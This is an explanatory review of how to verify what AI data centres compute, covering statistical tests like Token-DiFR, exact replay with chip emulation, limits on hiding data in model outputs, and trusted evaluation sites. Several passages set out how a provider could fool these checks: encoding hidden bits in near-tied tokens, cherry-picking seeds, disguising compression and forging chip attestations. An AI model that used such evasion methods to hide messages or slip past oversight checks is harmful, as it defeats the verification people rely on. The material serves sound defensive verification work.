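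An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at a time and splits each sum among many small units that work in parallel. The split depends on the kernel, a small program that the software selects based on the task and the size of the batch, among other things. Batch size depends on how many customers are using the service at that moment, so the last digits of one customer's result can change when other customers log on.

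Such differences usually have no visible effect because one token is much more likely than the others. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, with the same random seed each time, and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation. For a small Llama model on their own server, where the load did not vary, the figure was 99.8%.

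Chips of different generations also round differently. *EigenAI*, a paper by the company behind the system, reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips gave results identical to the last bit, while runs on the older A100 never matched those on the H100. Cankaya compared seven Nvidia products and found that the H100 and H200, which share the same arithmetic units, gave identical results. Individual chips of the same model also agreed with each other, so tiny manufacturing differences don't cause the mismatches, but faulty parts can. EigenAI's engineers traced some of their early mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by switching on error correction.

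Cankaya found only one source of true randomness. In some kernels, parallel units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In the tests, this occurred only in certain code for compressed models. All other variation followed from the set-up, and anyone who knew the set-up could reproduce it. A verifier can therefore either tolerate small differences or collect enough information to eliminate them.

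### Comparing answers statistically

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software then adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature scales the random numbers, so a higher temperature makes the text more varied. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A verifier that has the seed can regenerate the random numbers, so any remaining difference between its output and the provider's must come from the logits.

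Token-DiFR, a test that Karvonen and colleagues built on this fact, measures how badly the provider's token loses in the verifier's own run:

score = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

Here ℓ is a logit, g is a random number and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the token that wins in the verifier's run, and p marks the token the provider reported. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero. The following example, with invented numbers, has three tokens and a temperature of 1.

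| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the provider reported this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0 |
| dog | 1.50 | 0.55 | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| fox | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 2.20 |

The verifier expects "cat". An honest provider with slightly different rounding might compute logits of 1.97 for "cat" and 1.53 for "dog", which gives totals of 2.07 and 2.08, and report "dog". The score of 0.05 for "dog" reflects how close the two were. For "fox" to win, rounding would have to shift the totals by more than 2, so its score of 2.20 is strong evidence that something other than rounding changed the output.

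The verifier averages the scores of many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which it sets by testing honest runs. It caps very high scores so that a few outliers do not dominate the average. To get the logits for every position, the verifier feeds the whole recorded answer into the model in one pass. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer again token by token, and a mismatch at one token does not affect the comparison at the next.

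#### What the tests found

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. For the honest runs, they varied the chips, the number of chips sharing the model, and the software. Each dishonest run changed one thing. In one, they stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves money and slightly lowers quality. In others, they compressed the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, used the wrong seed, or raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

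The paper reports that over 98% of tokens match exactly between provider and verifier. This holds for the two smaller models, but for the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figure fell to between 95% and 97% on some honest set-ups. Compressed models still matched on 92% to 93% of tokens. Counting mismatches alone would therefore be a weak test, and a single mismatch is almost no evidence of cheating.

The scores separate the two cases much better. With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a run with 4-bit compression scored as more suspicious than an honest one about 99.9% of the time. That measure includes thresholds that produce many false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, the result was 0.977 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and it reached 1 with 1,000 tokens. Detecting the compressed working memory was harder and took up to 10,000 tokens, which is still a small amount for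 a service that produces billions a day.

A provider could try to disguise compression by adjusting the temperature until the average probability of its tokens looks normal. In the team's experiments, this worked against a simpler test that checks only those probabilities. Token-DiFR still detected the compression because the seed leaves few acceptable tokens.

The test was weaker when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on different chips varied so much that the test could not detect the change in temperature, even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed a planted bug that made the software pick at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Counting only the most extreme scores made the bug detectable at 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same chips and software, the ordinary average detected even the smallest changes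 within a few thousand tokens.

Someone also has to decide which runs count as honest. One widely used software package gave results for Qwen3-30B-A3B that differed from the reference about as much as did results from a run with compressed working memory. The team left the package out of the main analysis because a threshold loose enough to accept it would also have accepted the compression. An agreement would have to list the permitted software in advance.

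A small trial on real services showed the same difficulty. The team sent prompts to five companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B, with random choice switched off so no seed was needed. One company's answers were close to the uncompressed model's, and another's were consistent with the 8-bit compression it advertises. The other three deviated more, but at least two of them used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the gap. A verifier can tell from a high score that a provider ran something different from the reference, but not why. These spot checks are also easy to evade, because a provider could run the proper model only when random choice is off.

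The team did not test speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up inference by having a small model draft several tokens for the large model to accept or reject. To check output produced this way, the verifier would need a record of which tokens the large model accepted.

#### Fingerprints of the computation

When the provider and verifier produce the same token, Token-DiFR gives no information about the computation behind it. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares the model's intermediate values instead. For each token, the provider multiplies thousands of these values by an agreed random matrix to get a short list of numbers, and stores the list. The verifier does the same in its own run and measures the distance between the lists. Two to four tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression.

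This test also has a weakness, because a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the approved model afterwards and store valid fingerprints. The fingerprints prove that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests where the stakes are high.

### How much a tolerant check lets through

If the verifier would accept either "cat" or "dog", a dishonest provider can use "cat" to mean 0 and "dog" to mean 1. Over billions of tokens, it could smuggle out the weights of a secret model in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on such hidden messages. A position where the verifier would accept *k* tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero bits for one token, one bit for two and three bits for eight. The sum over all positions limits what any code could transmit.

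They applied this to four open models, with 500 prompts and up to 500 tokens per answer. Their check labels a token safe if its score is plausible, suspicious if its score is implausible but it is among the model's top eight choices, and dangerous otherwise. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that a provider who avoids detection can use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity for hidden messages. At that rate, if a data centre sends out a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

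A freely chosen token can carry about 16 bits, so 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token, close to the 0.1 bits that Cankaya and colleagues assume. But the data centre in their example produces so much text that a terabyte could leave in under three days, so a per-token limit is reassuring only if the number of tokens is small.

Tighter limits are possible in theory. Rinberg and colleagues consider a simplified case in which 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one. If the receiver does not know the seed and the provider has no time to try many alternative answers, the limit falls to just over 0.02 bits per token. They acknowledge that a determined attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual.

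The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² %, which is a hundred times lower. The results section shows the rate only in a graph and does not resolve the discrepancy. Anyone who plans to monitor a service for months would need to know which figure is right. The rate also counts only tokens in the dangerous class, and up to another 0.5% of honest tokens may be classed as suspicious.

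The limit also depends on several assumptions. The log must contain every answer and be protected from alteration. The checking machine must run the intended code and leak nothing. The attacker must be unable to predict the sample and must have no other way to send information out, such as through the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who has taken over a company's server, so the company itself can supply a trustworthy log and checker. Between rival states, the provider is the suspect, so other parties or devices have to supply both.

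A provider that chooses its own seeds can regenerate an answer until one version happens to spell out part of a secret. That answer would pass even a perfect recomputation, because it is a genuine output of the approved model. The seeds must therefore come from a source that the provider cannot influence, and the system must limit how often the provider may restart an answer.

### Replaying every bit

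The alternative to tolerating rounding errors is to reproduce them. According to Cankaya, the provider has to record five facts about each run:

1. the model of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the provider used
3. how the provider divided the model among its chips
4. the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the batch size is one extra number per step. The verifier also needs the seed and temperature, as in the statistical test. If a server reads new prompts and writes answers in the same batch, the provider must record that too.

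With these facts fixed, Cankaya ran a range of open models repeatedly on standard software and got identical results every time, except from the few compressed models whose kernels add numbers in random order. The simplest way to check a provider is therefore to rerun the work on the same kind of chip. The verifier has to repeat the original steps and can't use Token-DiFR's faster single pass, because processing a finished text involves different kernels and rounding from generating it.

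#### Imitating the chip in software

A verifier may not have the same chips, or may not trust them. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how an Nvidia chip rounds at each step. It adds numbers in the same order as the chip's arithmetic units and drops the same digits. Nvidia's chips use their own approximations for some functions, such as exponentials, so Cankaya fed every possible input to the chip and stored the outputs in a table of about four gigabytes.

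The tests covered four chip types (A100, H100, L40 and L40S) and Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights. For one type of layer, the emulator matched every intermediate value on all four chips. For the more complicated attention layer, it correctly predicted 71 million values with a 4,000-token input. Cankaya also ran the complete 36-layer model, but only on the A100 and with short inputs of 32 and 250 tokens, and again found no differences.

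The emulator achieved these perfect matches against CUTLASS, Nvidia's open library of kernels. Ordinary AI software uses cuBLAS, a closed library. The emulator matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S, but on the H100 it got about 38% of the values in one stage wrong for a 100-token input, because cuBLAS had selected a kernel whose workings Nvidia has not published. There were also mismatches on the L40, in one case even with 8,000 tokens. The errors were usually in the last digit or two, but an exact comparison fails on any difference.

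Emulation is slow, and it is practical only because the samples are small. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day would occupy about three modern server processors, and that imitating the chip's order of addition would raise this at least tenfold, to 30 or more. With ten times as many checks and much longer texts, the estimate is 275 processors, or 2,750 with the tenfold increase. The estimate for this larger workload assumes that processors run at peak speed, while the one for the smaller workload assumes 60% of peak. At 60%, the larger workload would need about 4,600 processors. This is more than the "tens to hundreds" in the main text, but still a modest expense compared with a data centre with 100,000 AI chips.

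#### Rounding errors as evidence

A verifier that can predict rounding errors can use them to detect undeclared changes to a computation. If a provider secretly adds a request to a batch, the batch size changes, which can alter the last digits of the other results. A modified kernel or an undeclared way of dividing the model can be detected in the same way. The verifier needs identical chips or an emulator. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 without emulation, the differences between the chips hid the effect of batch size.

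Even on identical chips, the digits don't always distinguish one batch size from another. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave the same digits. Batch size also often stopped affecting how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Some companies are removing the signal altogether, for good reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, built kernels for its DeepSeek-V4 models that give the same result at any batch size, which makes replay easier because the provider no longer has to record the batch size. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek describes the loss of speed as minimal, whereas an earlier attempt by Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20%. The custom kernels in *EigenAI* kept 95% to 98% of normal speed. But with such kernels, a hidden request does not affect the other answers in its batch. The parties to an agreement would have to choose between easy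 replay and the ability to detect hidden batch members, and they could require kernels whose results change with whatever they most want to monitor.

#### Where exact replay is unproven

The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya expects no fundamental obstacle, because repeated runs of several such models on real chips gave identical results, and the emulator already supports every type of operation in the code of one of them. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the emulator works on a model of frontier size. The tests also covered only Nvidia chips. Other researchers have described the arithmetic units of AMD's chips in similar detail, so an emulator for those seems feasible.

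Training is a bigger gap because its kernels are more likely to add numbers in random order, and Cankaya did not test them. Kernels that add in a fixed order exist, and DeepSeek already uses them. Jin and colleagues' system checks training, but it accepts results within a tolerance instead of requiring an exact match. It slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11% to 36% and stored 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The larger model had 14 billion weights, and fine-tuning is a much smaller job than training a frontier model from scratch.

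Jin and colleagues also tested inference, and their results are a good argument for requiring exact matches. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, honest runs differed so much that a tolerance wide enough to accept them could also let an attacker go undetected. Switching to 32-bit numbers made the differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but few providers would accept the extra cost of running their whole service in 32-bit.

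### Which check suits which claim

Token-DiFR is good enough for a regulator or customer who wants to know whether a company has replaced its model with a cheaper one. It works with standard software and tolerates some variation in hardware. A company that cheats to save money has to do so on a large share of its traffic, which is the kind of cheating a statistical test detects best. The test is of little use on a single short answer, because it needs hundreds or thousands of tokens. Activation-DiFR works on much shorter texts if the provider has stored the fingerprints.

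Exact replay suits rival states better than statistical checks. A state may care about a few hidden bits per answer or a few secret requests per batch, and both can fit within a statistical tolerance. Exact replay can also give a clear result on a single record, so the provider cannot blame a mismatch on rounding. The provider must document its set-up precisely and avoid kernels that perform operations in a random order. Until the emulator supports mixture-of-experts models, a verifier of frontier models would also need the same chips as the provider.

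Neither method shows what else the machines were doing. If a provider runs a separate secret job between requests, the recorded answers will still match. A match also doesn't show whether the use was allowed, because an approved model that wrote malicious code will write the same code when rerun. The evaluation environment still has to screen the content.

Both methods also need the weights, so the evaluation environment has to hold a working copy. Cryptographic proofs could in principle avoid this, but they are still far too slow for large models.

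## Finding a party both sides would trust with the weights

The evaluation environment needs the weights, the recorded data, and either the provider's type of chip or an emulator for it. Whoever controls that environment could copy the model or read customers' messages. Because nobody outside sees the comparison, they could also report a false violation as easily as a false pass.

A party trusted with the weights has to meet four conditions. It must keep them secret, even from a state's best hackers and spies. It must be independent of both sides. It needs the staff and hardware to run a frontier model. Finally, both sides must accept that hardware, because a rigged chip could leak secrets even if the operator is honest.

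| Candidate | Keeps the weights secret? | Independent? | Skill and hardware? | Machines both sides accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own isolated server | Yes | No | Yes | No, the verifier would object |
| A private auditor | Doubtful against a state | Of the company, but not of its own government | Some, but it needs the provider's type of chip | Only between a company and its regulator |
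| The other state | No | No | Yes, for the United States and China | No, the provider would object |
| A neutral state | Doubtful | Perhaps, if it can resist pressure | Few have both | Doubtful, if it buys commercial chips |
| An international agency | Doubtful | As far as its members allow | It would have to acquire both | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| A jointly built and inspected data centre | Only if its security holds, which nobody has shown | Yes, because neither side can act alone | Both sides supply them | The building and cables, but not the advanced chips |

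### Parties that already exist

Running the recomputation on the provider's own isolated server protects the weights best, because they stay in the building. This is good enough when the threat comes from outside the company, such as the intruder Rinberg and colleagues consider. A rival state cannot rely on it, since the provider could load a harmless model onto the server or write software that always reports a match. The problem is the provider's control of the server, which may be fine where it is. Cankaya's *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the 2026 system overview, proposes keeping the evaluation environment inside the provider's facility without giving the provider sole control of it.

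A company that has to satisfy a regulator usually turns to a private auditor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, cites a precedent in Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But those visitors only read the code, whereas an auditor that recomputes answers must hold a complete working model. The report also draws on a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. An audit firm would need defences at least as good as the provider's, or thieves would target the firm instead. The firm's own government could also order it to hand over the model.

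Human auditors add a further difficulty because engineers can't wipe a person's memory and prove it, as they can with a computer. An expert couldn't memorise a terabyte of weights but might well remember a clever training method. Harack and colleagues would therefore give people a narrow role, mainly when the automated checks give an unclear result. The assessors would see only what the provider had agreed to show them, and each judgement would send out a single bit indicating whether the material complies, possibly by flags that observers could see from far outside the building. Afterwards, the assessors might have to stay out of government and leading AI companies for some years. In extreme cases they might live and work at an isolated site for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations.

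The United States and China each have the skill to check the other's models. Direct inspection worked in nuclear arms control, where inspectors could count missiles without acquiring them. But an inspector who gets a copy of the weights has the model, so the provider would refuse. States assess one another in less sensitive fields. In the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, teams of experts from member states review other members' compliance. Harack and colleagues mention this as a possible template for AI. It would suit a review of a country's laws and inspectorates better than a check on what a particular model computed.

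A neutral state has less reason to falsify a verdict, but it would hold weights that both rivals' intelligence services want, and either rival could put pressure on its government. A host state can also monitor signals leaving the building, control who and what enters, and seize the site by force. Even an embassy depends on its host's restraint. To reduce the host's influence, Harack and colleagues suggest using several facilities in different countries, so that no single government can extract concessions by threatening to close one. Even an honest neutral operator would probably depend on chips that one of the rivals could have influenced, because the leading AI chips come from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei.

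An international agency would have the same trouble with chips. It would also have to be open enough for its members to trust it and discreet enough to handle their secrets, a tension the International Atomic Energy Agency has long faced. Harack and colleagues think an agency is most useful when three or more states have to run complicated procedures together, and they take no position on whether an AI agreement needs one. Such an agency also could not begin soon. Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that international proposals in this field were still concepts or in early negotiations.

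### A cluster that neither side controls alone

If the rivals can't agree on an existing party, they could build a facility that belongs to neither of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of this idea to verify rules on training. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the provider would keep enough records to show how the training had produced those weights. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could amass untracked chips.

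To test the provider's records, someone has to rerun parts of the training. Shavit proposed doing this on a neutral cluster of AI chips that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks. The provider must be confident that the cluster will not leak its weights and data, and the verifier must be confident that the cluster actually runs the computation and reports the correct result. The cluster outputs only a pass or a fail. The proposal needs one cluster for each type of chip, because different chips round differently. Cankaya's emulator might one day remove this requirement, but it does not yet cover training.

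In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) called the same kind of facility "a tall order" and listed it among the projects that must start early. They also pointed out that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often make up for missing technology.

#### The mutually verified data centre

Harack and colleagues give the most detailed plan, which uses two data centres that the provider and verifier have both inspected. The provider runs its normal work in one, on its own territory. The other is on neutral ground and is used for evaluation. The provider encrypts the relevant data and weights and sends them there, where the machines check them against the earlier commitments and run the verifier's tests. Both sides receive the results, and the machines then delete the material in a way both sides can confirm.

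The rivals build, maintain and guard the neutral site together, and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data, in case of an attack. This right would protect the weights, but a state that expected to fail a check could also use it to stop the check.

For newly trained models, the agreement could give the verifier more leverage. Hardware in the provider's data centre would lock the finished weights with two keys, one from each side. The provider could not use its model until it had passed the check and the verifier had released its key. If the agreement collapsed before then, the provider would lose the model and have to train it again. This gives the provider a strong incentive to cooperate, but it also lets the verifier hold a valuable model hostage.

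#### Checking the building, the machines and the code

Much of the physical inspection relies on familiar methods. Inspectors from both sides compare the building with its plans, identify the machines and trace the connections between them, then monitor the entrances and the staff. Cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors can detect that someone has opened a rack without revealing what its chips are computing. The inspectors would be busiest at the beginning, and would return later for repairs and upgrades, for random visits, and whenever either side demanded an inspection. Using an existing building might save construction time, but both sides would have to examine all of it.

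The sensors can leak secrets. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip uses confidential computing. Aggregated readings do not pose the same danger. Cutting the site off from all networks would block many leaks, and couriers could then bring the encrypted data and the keys separately. But an isolated site cannot easily send its monitoring data to the two capitals, and Harack and colleagues leave open how the two sides would monitor it reliably.

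Both sides would also review the software before it runs. This is straightforward for the code that compares a recomputed answer with the original, since nobody needs to keep that code secret. The verifier's tests are harder to review, because the provider must not see them but has to know that they do not extract its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side run its own tests on the parts the other side keeps hidden. These tests can never be perfect, but they would make a disguised attempt at theft harder. Harack and colleagues also recommend developing the shared parts in the open, with cash prizes for anyone who finds a flaw. American and Soviet technical teams set a precedent for joint development when they worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

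#### How large it has to be

Because the verifier checks only a small sample, the neutral site can be far smaller than the data centres it serves. A convenient unit is the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work on one task. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 chips that works as a single machine and is large enough to run many models. Harack and colleagues would leave at least a few feet between a pod and other equipment to make eavesdropping harder. AI chips fail often, and an inspector would need to be present for each replacement because someone could use the repair to hide tampering.

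The same report explores a larger enclosure for military use, a data centre inside a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container, and its owner could then move it to a secret location while sensors kept reporting that nobody had opened it. The report calls the idea highly speculative and describes an attack that could reveal the container's location. The verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and calculate where the container is from the exact time its sensors detect the disturbance.

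At the other extreme, states could move some of their ordinary AI work to neutral data centres. The weights would then never have to leave the site for a check, and a state that abandoned the agreement would lose the chips it had placed there. However, a successful attack on the site would expose much more.

#### Time and investment

Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, and they expect the narrow-purpose verification hardware outside the AI chips to take perhaps several months of focused work. They estimate that a full system would take a few years, assuming major investment. In their summary, they rate rules about data centres' computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

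The hardest part is securing the neutral data centre. No publicly known method would reliably protect it from the most capable states, and the authors knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by one. Letting a rival inspect the site makes it even harder to defend. The authors consider the neutral data centre a major uncertainty for the whole field and acknowledge that it might be infeasible. Their optimistic timetable depends on solving this security problem.

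### Attestation and trust in the chip maker

Inside the neutral data centre, Harack and colleagues would run the checks with confidential computing. This technology relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. To convince someone far away that the protected area is running the right program, the chip uses a procedure called remote attestation:

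1. The chip contains a secret key, which serves as its proof of identity.
2. When a program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with that key.
3. The remote party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the program it approved.

A valid signature shows that something holding a genuine key reported loading the approved program. Both sides still have to review the code, because the signature does not show that the program is harmless. It also cannot reveal a hidden circuit in the chip or a second, undeclared machine. Whoever accepts the signature has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as described and that nobody has extracted the key.

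Nvidia offers confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell AI chips, and it advertises that large Blackwell clusters can use it at close to normal speed. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen rest on technology that major providers already use, but judged none adequate against a provider with the capabilities of a powerful state, which might subvert attestation or lie about which model it runs.

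A state with physical access to its chips could forge their attestations. Confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper chips is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to the Nvidia document that Harack and colleagues cite. A state that owns thousands of these chips can practise on some of them in a secret laboratory until it finds a reliable method. Once it has extracted a key, it can sign whatever it likes, and the verifier will see a valid signature even if the chip isn't running. Shavit warned in 2023 that unlimited physical access undermines attestation.

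The verifier can make such an attack harder by sending each chip a cryptographic question every few seconds, which leaves little time to disconnect the chip and alter it. This does not help if the provider has already copied the key, because a fake chip could then answer correctly. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the installation and perhaps follow the chips from the factory. This is much more practical in a jointly guarded building with a few racks than across all of a country's data centres. Harack and colleagues point out that only the checking facility strictly needs confidential computing.

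Guards cannot protect against a chip that was rigged before it arrived. The manufacturer's home government could press the company to add a hidden function, hand over keys or certify counterfeit chips as genuine. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. A Chinese inspector has reason to worry about an Nvidia chip, as an American inspector would about a Huawei chip. Scher and Thiergart make a somewhat weaker claim, that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

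### Why inspectors cannot simply examine the chips

An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. The only known way to map them is to photograph one layer under a microscope, remove it and photograph the next, which destroys the chip. No known method can prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for the destroyed chip is weak evidence about the one still in use.

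As with traffic records, random sampling can help if the attacker has to alter many chips, provided the examination always recognises a rigged chip. But a single rigged chip may be enough to expose the data inside the secure area. If one chip in a 72-chip rack is rigged, inspectors who destroy half the chips to examine them will still miss it half the time.

Inspecting the chip under a microscope may not reveal the alteration either. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to parts of the silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers have shown that changing the dopants during manufacture can plant a malicious function without adding a component or changing the layout. Cankaya describes such changes as nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

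Rivals who wanted chips they could both trust could supervise the manufacturing together, but they would need access to designs and processes that companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC guard as trade secrets. They could also use older chips, which have larger features and a single layer that specialists can photograph reliably. Those chips are much slower, so they could be used to compare two hashes, but it would be difficult to rerun a frontier model on them.

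Another proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would surround an untrusted AI chip with simpler hardware that both sides can trust. A separate security processor would control what enters and leaves the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari warns that the security processor becomes a single point of failure, and says that no published work shows how much it would slow the AI chip down.

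The supporting electronics raise the same question of trust. A network receiver, for example, needs a sophisticated processor just to turn pulses of light into bits. According to Cankaya, it takes years and expensive facilities to harden such a processor enough for even one country's own security agencies to trust it.

### What nuclear inspectors achieved

Arms control researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal the warhead's design. Information barriers such as CIVET and TRIS solve this by keeping the measurement inside a closed system and showing only the verdict. The warhead's owner must trust that the system will not store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector must trust that it does not simply approve everything. An evaluation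 environment for AI raises the same two worries.

The electronics used to judge radiation measurements have been hard to trust, even though the task takes far less computing than running a frontier model. Cankaya writes that three decades of work have failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal custom chips, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. If researchers could not prove that a radiation detector has no vulnerabilities, they are unlikely to prove it soon for a rack of AI chips.

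That record is less discouraging for arms control itself, because treaties have worked without such proof. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States used purpose-built equipment to confirm that the missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility complied. This was difficult partly because some permitted missiles were very similar to banned ones. Work on the equipment began years before the two sides signed. Harack and colleagues add that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable.

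Ansari similarly argues that AI hardware should be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, as in the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An attack might succeed, but it would leave traces. That is enough to deter a covert adversary from falsifying verdicts, since the other side can reject a suspect verdict and repeat the check. Tamper evidence protects the weights less well, because the provider may learn from a broken seal that someone has copied its model but cannot get the model back. And if someone rigged the chip at the factory, the seal may be intact.

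New security features would also arrive slowly. Ansari reports estimates that the least mature mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. A small checking facility could start sooner because it needs only a few racks of the new chips, but it would still have to wait for the mechanisms to be developed and find a way to verify them. Cankaya therefore recommends having each side cross-check the results on its own machines, and giving very low priority to processors that two rivals can both trust.

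## Checking without a party that both sides trust

If the two sides can't agree on an advanced chip to trust, each can bring one that it trusts itself. In the design described in Cankaya's 2026 system overview, the provider and the verifier each install their own machine, both machines do the same work on the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless the results agree. Each side relies on its own machine for protection, the provider against leaks and the verifier against a false pass. The only things both sides have to trust are walls, cables and a few simple optical parts.

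The two sides then don't need a chip that they both trust, but each still needs its own trusted computing base. Cankaya sets a high standard for this base, saying that a side should trust only chips it has made and assembled at home.

### A check from start to finish

The evaluation environment would stand inside the provider's data centre, cut off from all networks. It would contain at least three small clusters of machines with different hardware, software and suppliers. The provider trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The whole environment might fit into three server racks. A check would run like this:

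1. The verifier sends in the hash of the record it wants to test, over a link that carries signals only inwards.
2. The provider supplies the recorded data behind the hash, the matching part of its manifest, the weights and the settings of the original run. Every cluster receives an identical copy.
3. Each cluster reassembles the packets into prompts, answers and files, and checks them against the hash and the manifest.
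4. Each cluster reruns the computation and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each cluster screens the content for forbidden models and uses.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts.
7. If the verdicts agree, a short message leaves over a cleaned link, and both sides see it.

If the check finds no violation, the message can be as short as the hash that the verifier sent in. If it finds one, the message can list the hashes of the suspicious data. Messages this short can carry little hidden information.

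If the provider cannot supply data that match the hash, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, someone has to investigate whether the cause is a false statement about the settings, a technical fault or an undeclared workload. If the clusters produce different results, nothing leaves the room, and the discrepancy triggers an investigation.

Because all clusters must agree, the provider's machine can block any message that contains a secret. It can also block an unwelcome verdict. The verifier would notice the missing verdict but would have evidence only of a disagreement, not of a violation.

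### Parts simple enough for both sides to inspect

An optical splitter copies a signal without processing it. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Another kind is a pattern etched into glass. As Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, neither contains transistors or software. Inspectors therefore only have to confirm with a microscope that the part contains no electronics, rather than prove that billions of transistors are harmless. If an inspection has to destroy the part, the two sides can make it easy to unplug, so that either can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

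The inward link uses an optical isolator, which lets light through in one direction only. Cankaya adds two safeguards. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser, so the receiver has no equipment for sending a reply. The provider also watches both ends of the isolator through splitters for light travelling backwards, which would reveal an attack.

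The outgoing link is harder to secure. A splitter lets the provider read every bit the verifier's machine sends, but the machine could hide more information in the colour or timing of the light. On a one-gigabit-per-second link, packet timing alone can carry up to about 82,000 hidden bits per second, according to research Cankaya cites. The provider therefore retransmits the signal with new light and timing, as at the network tap, and the verifier's machine uses another splitter to check that no verdict has changed.

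If the provider altered a verdict, the verifier's machine would have to raise an alarm over a channel that the provider cannot block and that cannot carry secrets. Cankaya lists such a channel as an open problem for the network tap, and the evaluation environment needs one too.

### A small instructor and a fast executor

A machine simple enough to trust is too slow to run a frontier model. Cankaya therefore divides each party's cluster into an instructor and an executor. The instructor is a small, trusted device that reads file headers, compares numbers and checks that both sides have signed the code. Engineers could build it from programmable chips and prove mathematically that its logic is correct. The executor consists of ordinary AI chips, which nobody has to trust.

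The instructor has the input of the original computation and the output that the provider claims. It sends only the input to the executor, which runs the model and returns a result for the instructor to compare with the claimed output. The instructor withholds the claimed output so that a rigged executor cannot copy it and can pass the check only by doing the computation.

This protection is easy to lose by accident. For example, the fast statistical test of Karvonen and colleagues feeds the complete recorded answer through the model in one pass, so the executor receives the answer. The instructor would then have to withhold something else, such as the model's intermediate values, as in Cankaya's example. A provider could also try to hide the expected result in the input for a rigged executor to find.

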